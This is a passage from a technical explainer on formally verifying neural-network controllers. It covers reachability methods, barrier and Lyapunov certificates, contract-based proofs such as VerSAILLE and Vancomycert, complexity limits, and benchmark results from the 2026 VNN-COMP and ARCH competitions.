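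The polynomial has to be accurate over the whole set, but a Taylor expansion matches a function closely only near one point. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, analyze the sigmoid, a smooth switch from 0 to 1 that controllers use to blend one mode into another. If the set is centred on the switch and extends further than π on either side, adding terms eventually makes the Taylor expansion worse. For inputs between −4 and 4, an expansion of degree ten is wrong by as much as 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the interval as a whole, is wrong by at most 0.00044. A sharper switch narrows the sets that a Taylor expansion can handle, and the limit is tightest where the controller is about to change modes.

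Splitting the starting set also helps. If a verifier divides the interval from −1 to 1 into equal pieces and applies plain interval arithmetic to each, the centre of every piece moves correctly towards zero, although each piece still grows 1.5 times wider per step. With 58 pieces, all the calculated positions stay within a metre of the centre line for ten steps. But the number of pieces rises quickly with the number of state variables. If four variables each needed 58 divisions, the verifier would have to track more than 11 million pieces.

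The number of pieces a verifier needs depends on the network as well as the plant. In one ARCH benchmark, a robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal. The tool CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 pieces to verify a conventionally trained controller, but only 25 for one whose training took whole sets of states into account. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce this work by combining forward analysis with backward analysis, which starts from a target set and works out which earlier states lead to it.

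### Branch and bound over the whole loop

Branch and bound on graphics processors works well for verifying a network alone, but a plant contains operations, such as speed multiplied by the cosine of a heading, that network verifiers do not always bound well. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues published CLIPPER, an algorithm that applies branch and bound to the network and the plant together.

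CLIPPER treats all the steps up to the time limit as one long calculation, in which copies of the network alternate with copies of the plant's equations. CROWN's backward substitution can pass through the whole chain if every nonlinear operation has a linear upper and lower bound. For each nonlinear term in the plant's equations, CLIPPER first uses a grid of points to compute limits that also hold between the points. It then places one flat surface below these limits and another above them. As in alpha-CROWN, the slopes are adjustable and every choice of slope gives a sound bound. Bounding each term as a whole sacrifices some precision for speed. In a test on a model car, bounding the multiplication and the cosine separately gave a set about a third of the size but took seven times as long.

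The algorithm has two modes. The faster one computes a box for each step from the box before it. It bounds the network and plant jointly within a step, so x + u becomes 0.5x before the algorithm takes any maximum. This mode would therefore handle the taxiing example correctly. The wrapping effect would remain, though, because the mode discards the relations between variables at the end of each step. The slower mode carries the linear bounds back to the starting state. In the rotation example, the eight turns would cancel and the final set would be exactly the original square. CLIPPER uses the slower mode only at steps where the boxes fail the check.

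If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem. It can fix a ReLU unit on or off, as an open-loop verifier does, or divide the range of a state variable at the start or at any later step. For example, it could consider runs in which the aircraft is left of the centre line at step 15 separately from runs in which it is on the right. The verifier must then compute new bounds for all later steps in each case, using that case's smaller set of states.

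CLIPPER chooses each split by estimating how strongly each candidate affects the final bound. On the ARCH benchmarks, it always split a state variable rather than a unit. The networks in these benchmarks are small, and most of the looseness came from the plant. In the model car's controller, only 7 of 500 units could be either on or off in the first pass. Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with a version that could split only the starting set. With 96 pieces each, the full version produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller and took 15 to 25% more time.

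CLIPPER returns its results as boxes, so it still loses precision to the wrapping effect when the plant rotates the set. It also replaces the plant's continuous motion with a series of jumps, which can change the answer.

### What a verdict on VerticalCAS depends on

VerticalCAS is a simplified collision avoidance system that Julian and Kochenderfer based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X. It advises a pilot how to climb or descend to avoid an intruder in level flight. The state consists of the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft, the aircraft's climb rate, the time until the two lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Of the nine possible advisories, "clear of conflict" leaves the pilot free, two forbid climbing or descending, and two require a climb or descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The other four require a stronger climb or descent, to at least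 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. Nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, are used to select a new advisory every second.

The plant model includes the pilot. After an ordinary advisory, the pilot accelerates up or down at a quarter to a third of g, the acceleration of gravity, until the aircraft complies. After a strengthened advisory, the pilot accelerates at a third of g. Under "clear of conflict", the acceleration is at most an eighth of g in either direction.

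Julian and Kochenderfer divided the states into 3.65 million cells and spent 175 processor-hours bounding the networks. They proved that from every altitude and climb rate in the model's range, 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the aircraft would be at least 100 feet apart vertically when that loss occurred. The proof fails if the pilot may accelerate at up to half of g.

The proof also fails if the pilot may respond up to three seconds late. An aircraft slightly below the intruder might receive an order to descend but keep climbing for a few seconds and end up above it. The system would then order a climb just as the pilot began to follow the order to descend, and the cycle could repeat until the aircraft came too close. Adding a rule that the system can reverse its advice at most once made the proof succeed again, even with the delay.

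The ARCH competition uses a smaller problem. The intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it at one of four speeds. The vertical gap has to stay above 100 feet for ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses from a short list of permitted values. Since some tools cannot follow every choice efficiently, the organisers let them assume a single response. Under the "middle" rule the pilot always picks the middle value, and under the "worst" rule the pilot picks the value that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. Sasaki and colleagues report these verdicts for 2026:

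| Initial descent (feet per second) | "Middle" response | "Worst" response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | refuted |
| 25.5 | refuted | refuted |
| 28.5 | refuted | refuted |

The second row shows that a verdict can depend on a small difference in how hard the pilot pulls up. Suppose the gap is 129 feet and the first advisory is an ordinary one to stop descending. By the benchmark's equations, a pilot who pulls up at the middle value, 7/24 of g, never comes closer than 102.8 feet. A pilot who pulls up at a quarter of g, only 1/24 of g less, is within 97.7 feet after three seconds.

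In the last two rows, no advisory could have met the requirement, so the refutations are not evidence of a bad network. At 25.5 feet per second, even an immediate pull-up at a third of g leaves a gap of only 99.5 feet after two seconds. A violation is also not a near-collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The proofs in the first row cover only two patterns of response, not all the mixtures that the original requirement allows. The "worst" rule picks the most dangerous acceleration for the next second, but a different choice might lead the networks to issue worse advice later.

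### Sampled and continuous control

Most digital controllers read the state at regular intervals and hold their command constant in between, while the plant moves continuously. Not all verifiers model this, and the difference changed a result in the 2026 competition. In the single-pendulum benchmark, a controller must bring a tilted pendulum to within one radian of upright after half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and all three proved the requirement. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and it found a run still outside the required range after half a second.

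Akinwande and colleagues studied a third version, in which the plant also moves in steps of 0.05 seconds. A command changes the pendulum's velocity at the next step, but its angle only at the step after that. A simulated run of this version also broke the requirement. Each verdict can be correct for its own model, so an engineer has to know which model matches the actual product.

A proof about a plant modeled in discrete steps can extend to continuous motion. Xie and Alanwar explain that the verifier would need a guaranteed bound on the difference between the stepped model and the continuous motion at every step, and another on the states between steps. Their own proofs include neither bound and apply only to the stepped model.

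### The plant model and the time limit

All these methods assume the plant's equations are correct. In ARCH's cruise-control benchmark, for example, the car ahead brakes in one prescribed way, so a proof does not cover harder braking. Engineers can allow for model errors by adding a bounded disturbance, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for the car in the valley, but this enlarges the sets and makes the proof harder.

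The proofs also hold only up to the time limit. This suits an encounter between two aircraft, which ends when they have passed each other, but a cruise controller may run for hours, and the ARCH benchmark covers only five seconds. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) showed in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that, without a time limit, the reachability problem for such systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Their method, tested on a variant of VerticalCAS, therefore checks only a bounded number of steps.

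## How can safety be proved for unlimited time?

A proof that covers only a fixed number of steps can miss a slow failure. Suppose a steady crosswind pushes the taxiing aircraft 0.6 metres to the right between decisions, so that next x = x + 0.5π(x) + 0.6. An aircraft that starts on the centre line is 2.75 metres off after 20 steps, or ten seconds. A reachability proof covering only those 20 steps would correctly show that the aircraft stays within five metres. But the controller can correct by at most half a metre per step, so the aircraft keeps drifting by 0.1 metres a step and passes five metres at step 43.

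Engineers can prove safety for unlimited time with a safety certificate function, which assigns a number to every state. If no single step can take that number past a limit, no sequence of steps can either. The verifier then has to check only one step from each state in a region, so errors do not build up over time.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is negative on every unsafe state and zero or positive on the region where the system should remain. For a system that moves in steps, with g taking each state to the next, the condition is

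h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The value of h may fall, but each step can remove at most a fraction α of what is left. After t steps, h is at least (1 − α)^t times its starting value, which is never negative.

Suppose the wind can push the taxiing aircraft up to 0.5 metres either way at each step, and let h(x) = 5 − |x|. In still air, an aircraft within five metres of the centre line ends each step at most 0.9|x| away from it. The worst case is |x| = 5, where the offset falls to 4.5. With the wind, the offset after a step is at most 0.9|x| + 0.5, so

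h(next x) ≥ 5 − 0.9|x| − 0.5 = 0.9(5 − |x|) = 0.9·h(x)

The condition holds with α = 0.1, and the aircraft stays within 5 metres forever. With a wind of 0.6 metres, the condition fails because one step can take the aircraft from 5 metres to 5.1.

For continuous motion, Li and colleagues give the condition ∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x), where f is now the rate at which the state changes and α is any positive number. The left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. At the boundary of the region, h is zero, so this rate cannot be negative and the system cannot leave the region.

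A control barrier function requires only that, in each state, some permitted command satisfies the condition. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) describes how engineers can use one to look for either a certified region that contains all the starting states or the largest certified region inside the safe set. In both cases, the proof shows that a safe command always exists but not that a particular network chooses it.

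### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V proves stability. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. After t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. This shrinks towards zero, so the system approaches the resting point. For the taxiing controller in still air, V(x) = |x| satisfies the condition with κ = 0.1 up to five metres from the centre line. An aircraft that starts five metres away is therefore within 5 × 0.9^t metres after t steps. If the controller decides only every 2.5 seconds, V grows by half at each step near the centre line and the condition fails, as it should.

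The system must also stay inside the region where the verifier checked the condition. Li and colleagues choose a box B and a level ρ, and ask the verifier to show that every x in B satisfies at least one of these statements:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) is in B

A system that starts in B with V below ρ can then never leave that part of the box. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system settles, and the certified region is a subset of it. The taxiing controller's region of attraction in still air is the whole line, but a certificate checked on a ten-metre box covers only those ten metres.

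A steady push of 0.5 metres would stop the aircraft from settling on the centre line, but the aircraft would remain safe. The tutorial also covers such cases. If a disturbance can add at most d to V at each step, then V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + d, and V never rises above ρ as long as d is at most κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 5, the largest allowable push is 0.5 metres, the same limit as before.

### Training a certificate

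Finding h or V by hand is hard for a complicated plant, so researchers often train it as a second network, sometimes together with the controller. A common procedure is a loop:

1. Train the candidate to satisfy the conditions on a sample of states.
2. Search for states that violate them, using gradient steps or a verifier.
3. Add those states to the training data and retrain.
4. When the search finds nothing more, run a sound verifier over the whole region.

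An experiment in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the last step, the counterexample loop, is essential. The researchers trained a controller and a Lyapunov function to balance a pole on a cart, a system with four state variables. After initial training alone, the controller passed every test on simulated trajectories, but formal verification never succeeded. When they added the loop, verification succeeded in every run. The loop also failed without the initial training, because it produced more counterexamples than retraining could remove.

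The tutorial lists this need for a good starting point as one weakness of the method. Another is that the resulting networks can be hard to verify. Certified training addresses this second weakness by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. This is possible because bound propagation consists of differentiable operations. Training then reduces the worst violation that the bounds allow in each small part of the region, instead of the violation at sampled points. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, Li and colleagues report that certified training produced a model five times faster to verify.

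### Random disturbances

Many disturbances have no useful upper limit. A strong enough gust, however unlikely, can make almost any controller fail, so a proof can at most bound the probability of failure. The certificate for this is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never greater than its current value.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use a function V with four properties:

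- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 on the starting states.
- V is at least β on the unsafe states.
- Outside the goal and the unsafe states, V decreases on average as the system moves.

The system then has a probability of at least 1 − 1/β of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state. The bound follows from Ville's inequality. A gambler who starts with one pound and plays games that are fair or worse has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding twenty pounds. Likewise, V has at most a 1/β chance of ever climbing from 1 to β.

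*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves one step towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips one step back with probability 1/4. Suppose there is a drop five steps behind its starting point. Let k be the number of steps the robot is behind its start, negative when it is ahead, and let the certificate be V = 2^k. The expected next value is 3/4 × V/2 + 1/4 × 2V = 7V/8, so V decreases on average. Since V is 1 at the start and 32 at the drop, the probability that the robot ever falls is at most 1/32, or about 3%. The certificate V = 3^k would give a bound of 1/243, which is about the true probability. A loose bound may therefore reflect a poor choice of certificate rather than a dangerous system.

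Kong and colleagues trained controllers and certificates together by dividing the state space into cells and adding up the worst violation that the bounds allowed in each. When this total reaches zero, the certificate is valid and no separate verification is needed. One of their systems was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, with three state variables, moving from near-hover to forward flight under random disturbances. They proved a success probability of at least 95%, and every simulated flight succeeded. They had set 95% as their target, so we can't infer from the gap between the proof and the simulations how much higher a probability they could have proved.

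For a fixed controller, this method worked on systems with up to five state variables. For larger systems, testing random samples of states showed, with very high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. With ten variables and a million samples, that part was at most about 0.013% of the sampling distribution. Sampling doesn't locate the states where the conditions fail, and the success probability is guaranteed only if they hold everywhere, so the result is strong statistical evidence rather than a proof.

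### Contraction metrics

A drone that follows a changing route has no single resting point, so contraction is a better property for such systems. In a contracting system, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at a guaranteed rate, so a drone that starts away from its planned route converges to it. The taxiing controller is contracting within a metre of the centre line, where each step halves the distance between two aircraft. It isn't contracting further out under the ordinary measure of distance, because aircraft three and four metres from the line both move half a metre and remain a metre apart.

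A contraction metric is a measure of distance, which may vary from state to state, chosen so that distances do shrink. For a metric M(x) and a closed-loop system with rate of change f, the standard condition is that the matrix

M·J + Jᵀ·M + Ṁ + 2c·M

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. J is the matrix of derivatives of f, Ṁ is the rate at which M changes as the system moves, and c is the rate of convergence. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and a metric for a quadrotor with ten state variables, and certified the condition over a large region in under 11 minutes.

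### Proving a contract once

The contract route divides the proof in two. Engineers first prove that any controller that meets a simple condition, called a contract, keeps the plant safe for ever. A network verifier then checks that the network meets the contract. For the taxiing aircraft in still air, the contract could require the command u to satisfy |x + 0.5u| ≤ 5 whenever |x| ≤ 5. By induction, any controller that meets this contract keeps the aircraft within five metres. The verifier has to show only that π(x) meets it for x between −5 and 5. If the developers retrain the network, they can reuse the first proof and repeat only the network check.

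*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) develops this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. The first proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. In the paper's cruise-control example, the contract always allows full braking, and allows other accelerations only if the gap and relative speed meet certain constraints. An existing technique turns the contract into a formula that defines which commands are permitted in each state. The proof also supplies an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves while its controller obeys the contract. If a sound verifier shows that the network's command satisfies the formula in every state of the invariant, a theorem in the paper extends the safety proof to the network.

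These formulas often contain squares and products, which most network verifiers cannot handle. The Mosaic algorithm therefore replaces the nonlinear terms with linear approximations and uses an ordinary verifier to find possible violations. It then checks each possible violation exactly, with every network unit fixed on or off so that the check involves only the few input variables.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS, using a contract from an earlier proof about ACAS X. They considered intruders in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, and analyzed eight of the nine networks, leaving out the one for "clear of conflict". The two networks that run after the system has told the pilot not to climb or not to descend passed. The other six, which run after an order to climb or descend, failed. In one counterexample, the system orders a strong descent after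 ordering a climb, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS followed encounters from 40 seconds out. VerSAILLE checks every state in the invariant, which may include states that the networks would never reach from that starting point. This makes the test stricter, although the counterexample above is still an avoidable near-collision. Even the two successful proofs assume that the intruder flies level. When the researchers let it climb or descend, they found counterexamples for those networks too.

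The contract also has to match the network's training environment. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a model of a highway car avoids collisions in a single lane on trips of any length, with varying reaction times and braking force. When they compared the model with the case study's simulator, they found that the simulator was inconsistent with the written specification. After trying to fix the inconsistencies, they found numerous counterexamples, which pointed to problems in the training environment.

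### Vancomycert

In *Vancomycert* (June 2026), Sirman, Conway and colleagues applied a similar division of work to medicine. Too much vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the patient. The researchers trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours and set out to prove that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit L.

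Their drug model treats the body as a single compartment. A dose D taken at time 0 contributes this concentration at time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (Vd·(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and Vd is the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a single peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses.

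The condition on the network concerns a single decision. If the current concentration is c and the network chooses the dose f(c), then

c + K·f(c) ≤ L

where K is the peak concentration from one unit of the drug. K is a constant for each patient, so the condition is linear and a network verifier can check it. For illustration, suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour, Vd is 50 litres and L is 20 milligrams per litre. A single dose peaks after about 2.6 hours, and each milligram adds 0.0155 milligrams per litre at the peak. If the current concentration is 8, the largest permitted dose is about 775 milligrams.

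The condition keeps the concentration at or below L indefinitely, provided that each dose's contribution peaks before the next dose is given. At each decision, the contributions of earlier doses are already falling, so their total never again exceeds its current value, c. The new dose adds at most L − c, so the concentration stays within the limit until the next decision. The same argument applies at every later decision.

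Two programs each check part of the proof. Marabou, a network verifier, checks the one-step condition for every concentration from 0 to L and for wide ranges of the network's other four inputs: temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Rocq, a proof assistant, checks the reasoning about the drug model and the induction over doses. A specification language called Vehicle produces the input for both programs from a single file, which reduces the risk that they use different versions of the condition.

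The formula for K contains exponentials that Vehicle can't represent exactly, so the researchers supply upper and lower approximations, which have to be justified in Rocq. Marabou can't handle the strict inequality that appears when it searches for a violation of a "less than or equal to" condition, so the researchers prove a strict version of the condition for concentrations up to 99% of L. Above that, they require the dose to be so small that they count it as zero.

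The result is a complete argument from a trained network to a safety property with no time limit, but it's still far from a clinical guarantee:

- **The drug model is simple.** Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin use several compartments. Their model also assumes oral doses, whereas doctors usually treat severe infections with intravenous vancomycin because the gut absorbs very little of it.
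- **The patient's constants must be right.** In the example above, if Vd were really 40 litres and not 50, the "safe" dose of 775 milligrams would raise the concentration to about 23.
- **The theorem omits the starting concentration.** As written, its total includes only the doses that the controller has given. This makes no difference for a patient who starts with none of the drug, and the same induction should work if the total included the amount left from earlier treatment.
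- **The training data are synthetic.** They come from 50 simulated patients whose doses followed a fixed rule, and the researchers did not evaluate how well the network treats infections. A controller that gave almost no drug would also satisfy the safety property.
- **Rocq does not check Marabou's work.** The network result enters Rocq as an axiom, so an error in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the conclusion.

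### How far the guarantees extend

Certified regions used to be very small. In 2025, Li and colleagues compared their certified regions of attraction with those from three earlier methods. Theirs were about two to six times larger than the best earlier result on six systems with two state variables, and about 330 times larger for the pole on a cart. Each method trains its own controller, so some of the gain probably comes from better controllers rather than tighter certificates. The earlier methods also modelled motion in discrete steps. Still, the comparison shows that a small certified region can reflect the limits of the method more than the limits of what a controller could achieve.

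The paper's largest improvement, a factor of about 150,000 for a quadrotor with six state variables, rests on a search that found no counterexamples, not on a proof. The researchers formally proved only that this system never leaves a particular smaller region once inside it. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged, so the controller may well be stable. But longer searches still often found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so the Lyapunov function doesn't prove stability.

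A certified region also offers little protection if the system can leave it. Harapanahalli and colleagues certified contraction for positions within ten metres of the origin and speeds up to five metres per second, both measured along each axis, and for roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. They did not prove that the quadrotor stays in this region, and some simulated trajectories left it. These returned and converged, but the proof does not cover them. The proof also does not limit the commands, so a real motor might be unable to carry them out.

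A safety proof also doesn't cover disturbances that its model leaves out. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but their analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. A certificate that assumed only typical winds would not have revealed this.

Engineers can also check during operation whether a certificate's assumptions still hold. This is difficult for random systems, because a supermartingale may rise by chance even when the assumptions hold. The monitor proposed by Giacobbe and colleagues places imaginary bets that the certificate will rise by more than its conditions allow. It starts with one unit and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. If the conditions hold, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however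 long the monitor runs.

This limits false alarms but not missed violations. In one test, the researchers weakened a standard linear controller by 5%, which violated the certificate's conditions throughout every run. Three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in only 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs. When the researchers weakened the controller by 20%, all three versions detected every case, but typically needed 1,300 to 2,300 observations.

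## How large a policy can be verified, and at what cost?

The difficulty of verifying a policy depends as much on the property being proved as on the network, so no single size limit applies. In 2026, verifiers proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but none could prove that a spacecraft steered by a network of 512 units would stay within a speed limit for 40 seconds.

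### Worst-case hardness

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

One way to see this is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses that each join up to three true-or-false variables with "or", and the aim is to make every clause true at once. Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause "p or q or not r" fails only when p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, so the unit

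ReLU(r − p − q)

outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. To penalise values in between, the network adds this term for each variable:

ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − 0.5)

This term is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, and positive between them. The sum of all these terms is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. The specification "the output is always positive" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

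This result concerns the worst case as networks grow, and is little guide to how hard a typical controller is to verify. The annual verification competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools settled all of them in 2026, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

The worst case also requires many inputs. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 units divides its input plane into at most 45,151 regions and is linear within each. A program could check these regions one by one, even though 300 units have 2^300 conceivable on-off combinations. The maximum number of regions rises steeply with more inputs or layers.

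NP-completeness also affects the size of proofs. A counterexample is a short proof that a specification is violated, but no known form of proof is comparably short for every specification that holds, so the record of a successful verification can be enormous.

### What no algorithm can decide

Closed-loop questions can be harder still. For a plant whose steps follow polynomial equations, an algorithm can in principle settle any safety question about a fixed number of steps, because the question can be written as one finite formula about real numbers. Akintunde and colleagues showed that no algorithm can settle every case when the number of steps is unbounded.

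A related limit applies to finding the states from which an accident is unavoidable. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) call these states the losing set in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, and note that computing it exactly is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches.

No method works for every system, because the problem is undecidable, but many individual systems can still be proved safe. Some of these proofs use barrier functions. Reachability analysis can also prove a system safe. If all the states computed for one step lie inside those computed for the step before, and no state computed so far is unsafe, the system stays safe forever.

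### The 2026 competition for networks alone

The best evidence on open-loop verification comes from VNN-COMP 2026. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the teams chose a machine with 32 virtual processors and one 24-gigabyte graphics card, which is modest by the standards of AI research. Each benchmark's proposer set its time limits, which averaged about 141 seconds per problem.

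Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and PyRAT third with 2,679. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

In 2017, Reluplex needed hours to check some properties of the ACAS Xu networks and timed out on others. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the time limit, including every case on which Reluplex had timed out. Alpha-beta-CROWN took about two seconds on many of the instances.

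Progress since the previous year is harder to measure because the totals are not comparable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice of machines and time rules, but a regular track of only 16 benchmarks. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN did report that year that a new technique for discarding parts of the input set during the search cut the running time for verifying Lyapunov functions by more than half.

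### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The benchmark networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the largest were not the hardest:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
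| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

PyRAT proved 15 properties of the largest network but none of the smallest, where it found eight counterexamples. Only two of the 13 tools completed any proofs on the quadrotor benchmark.

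The size of the input set explains much of this. Some of the VGG16 specifications allow only one pixel to change. Few units can switch on or off in response to such a small change, and the rest behave linearly, so the verifier has few units to split. The quadrotor specifications cover whole bands of the state space, and the Lyapunov condition has to hold everywhere in them. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether image classifiers for indoor robots tolerate camera movements. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

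The number of inputs matters because a verifier can cover a two-dimensional input space with small pieces, but not a 3,000-dimensional one. This is why the lattice networks are manageable to verify even with 67 million parameters, most of which are zero.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units can be either on or off. Alpha-beta-CROWN still settled all 120 instances in the benchmark based on this program, but SuperSimple, which does no splitting, settled only 52.

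The 94% figure also depends on the choice of instances. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of small text classifiers with 128 hidden units each, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled every instance in it. It settled 91% of the remaining instances.

Selection can also make a benchmark harder. For the transformers, the designers removed every instance that a simple search could refute or a basic bound calculation could prove. A less selective sample would probably have given a higher share of proofs than 123 of 200. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, and no competitor found a counterexample. However, ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the track.

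### Closed loops

Verified closed-loop systems are much smaller. The 2026 ARCH competition had 12 benchmarks and four tools. Sasaki and colleagues report that its networks have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, and that its controllers have at most 12 inputs and six outputs (not counting the advisory scores of VerticalCAS). The organisers reused all the 2025 benchmarks, and the verdicts hardly changed. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on one pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14.

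These are the times for some of the proofs on a server with a 64-core processor:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | no result | not proved |

The quadrotor task shows that how hard a policy is to verify depends at least as much on the method as on the size of the system. A network with three layers of 64 units has to bring the aircraft to a set altitude within five seconds. The system has 12 state variables, six of which are uncertain at the start. CORA, which stores the reachable states as polynomial zonotopes, finished in about half a minute. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers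 made the starting range of each uncertain variable a hundred times narrower, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

The docking task has remained unsolved for another year, although the spacecraft's dynamics are linear and have only four state variables. The spacecraft's speed must never exceed 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre of distance from its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition.

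The starting conditions also leave very little room for error. At the nearest starting point, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the highest starting speed is 0.396, so a verifier that overestimates the speed there by 2% can no longer prove the property. JuliaReach did prove it when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which reduced the highest speed to 0.198.

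The cart-pole problem is also unsolved in its original form. CORA proved the requirement after its developers shrank each starting range to 40% of its width, which left about 2.6% of the original set of starting states.

CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound method for whole control loops, covers the most problems of this kind in discrete time. Akinwande and colleagues report that it solved 10 of 12 instances from the 2025 ARCH competition, compared with eight for CORA. But four of the 12 specifications do not hold in discrete time, and on those a tool counted as successful if it computed a reachable set. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that do hold, one more than CORA. It failed on the quadrotor and the docking task. CORA also failed on the discrete-time quadrotor, although it proved the continuous-time version in 2026.

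### Computing time and expert time

Most of these proofs are cheap to run. The time limits for the whole regular track of VNN-COMP add up to 132 hours per tool, and cloud machines of this kind rent for a few dollars an hour, so a complete run costs at most a few hundred dollars.

Hard instances can take much longer. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%. On a single machine, running those 2,994 problems to the time limit would take about 830 hours, or five weeks, and produce no verdicts.

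In the worst case, each further level of splitting doubles the number of cases, so ten times the computation allows only about three more levels. Better bounds or a better choice of splits can help far more. On a model car from the ARCH benchmarks, CORA completed a proof in 13 seconds and CLIPPER in 79, while two earlier solvers took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds.

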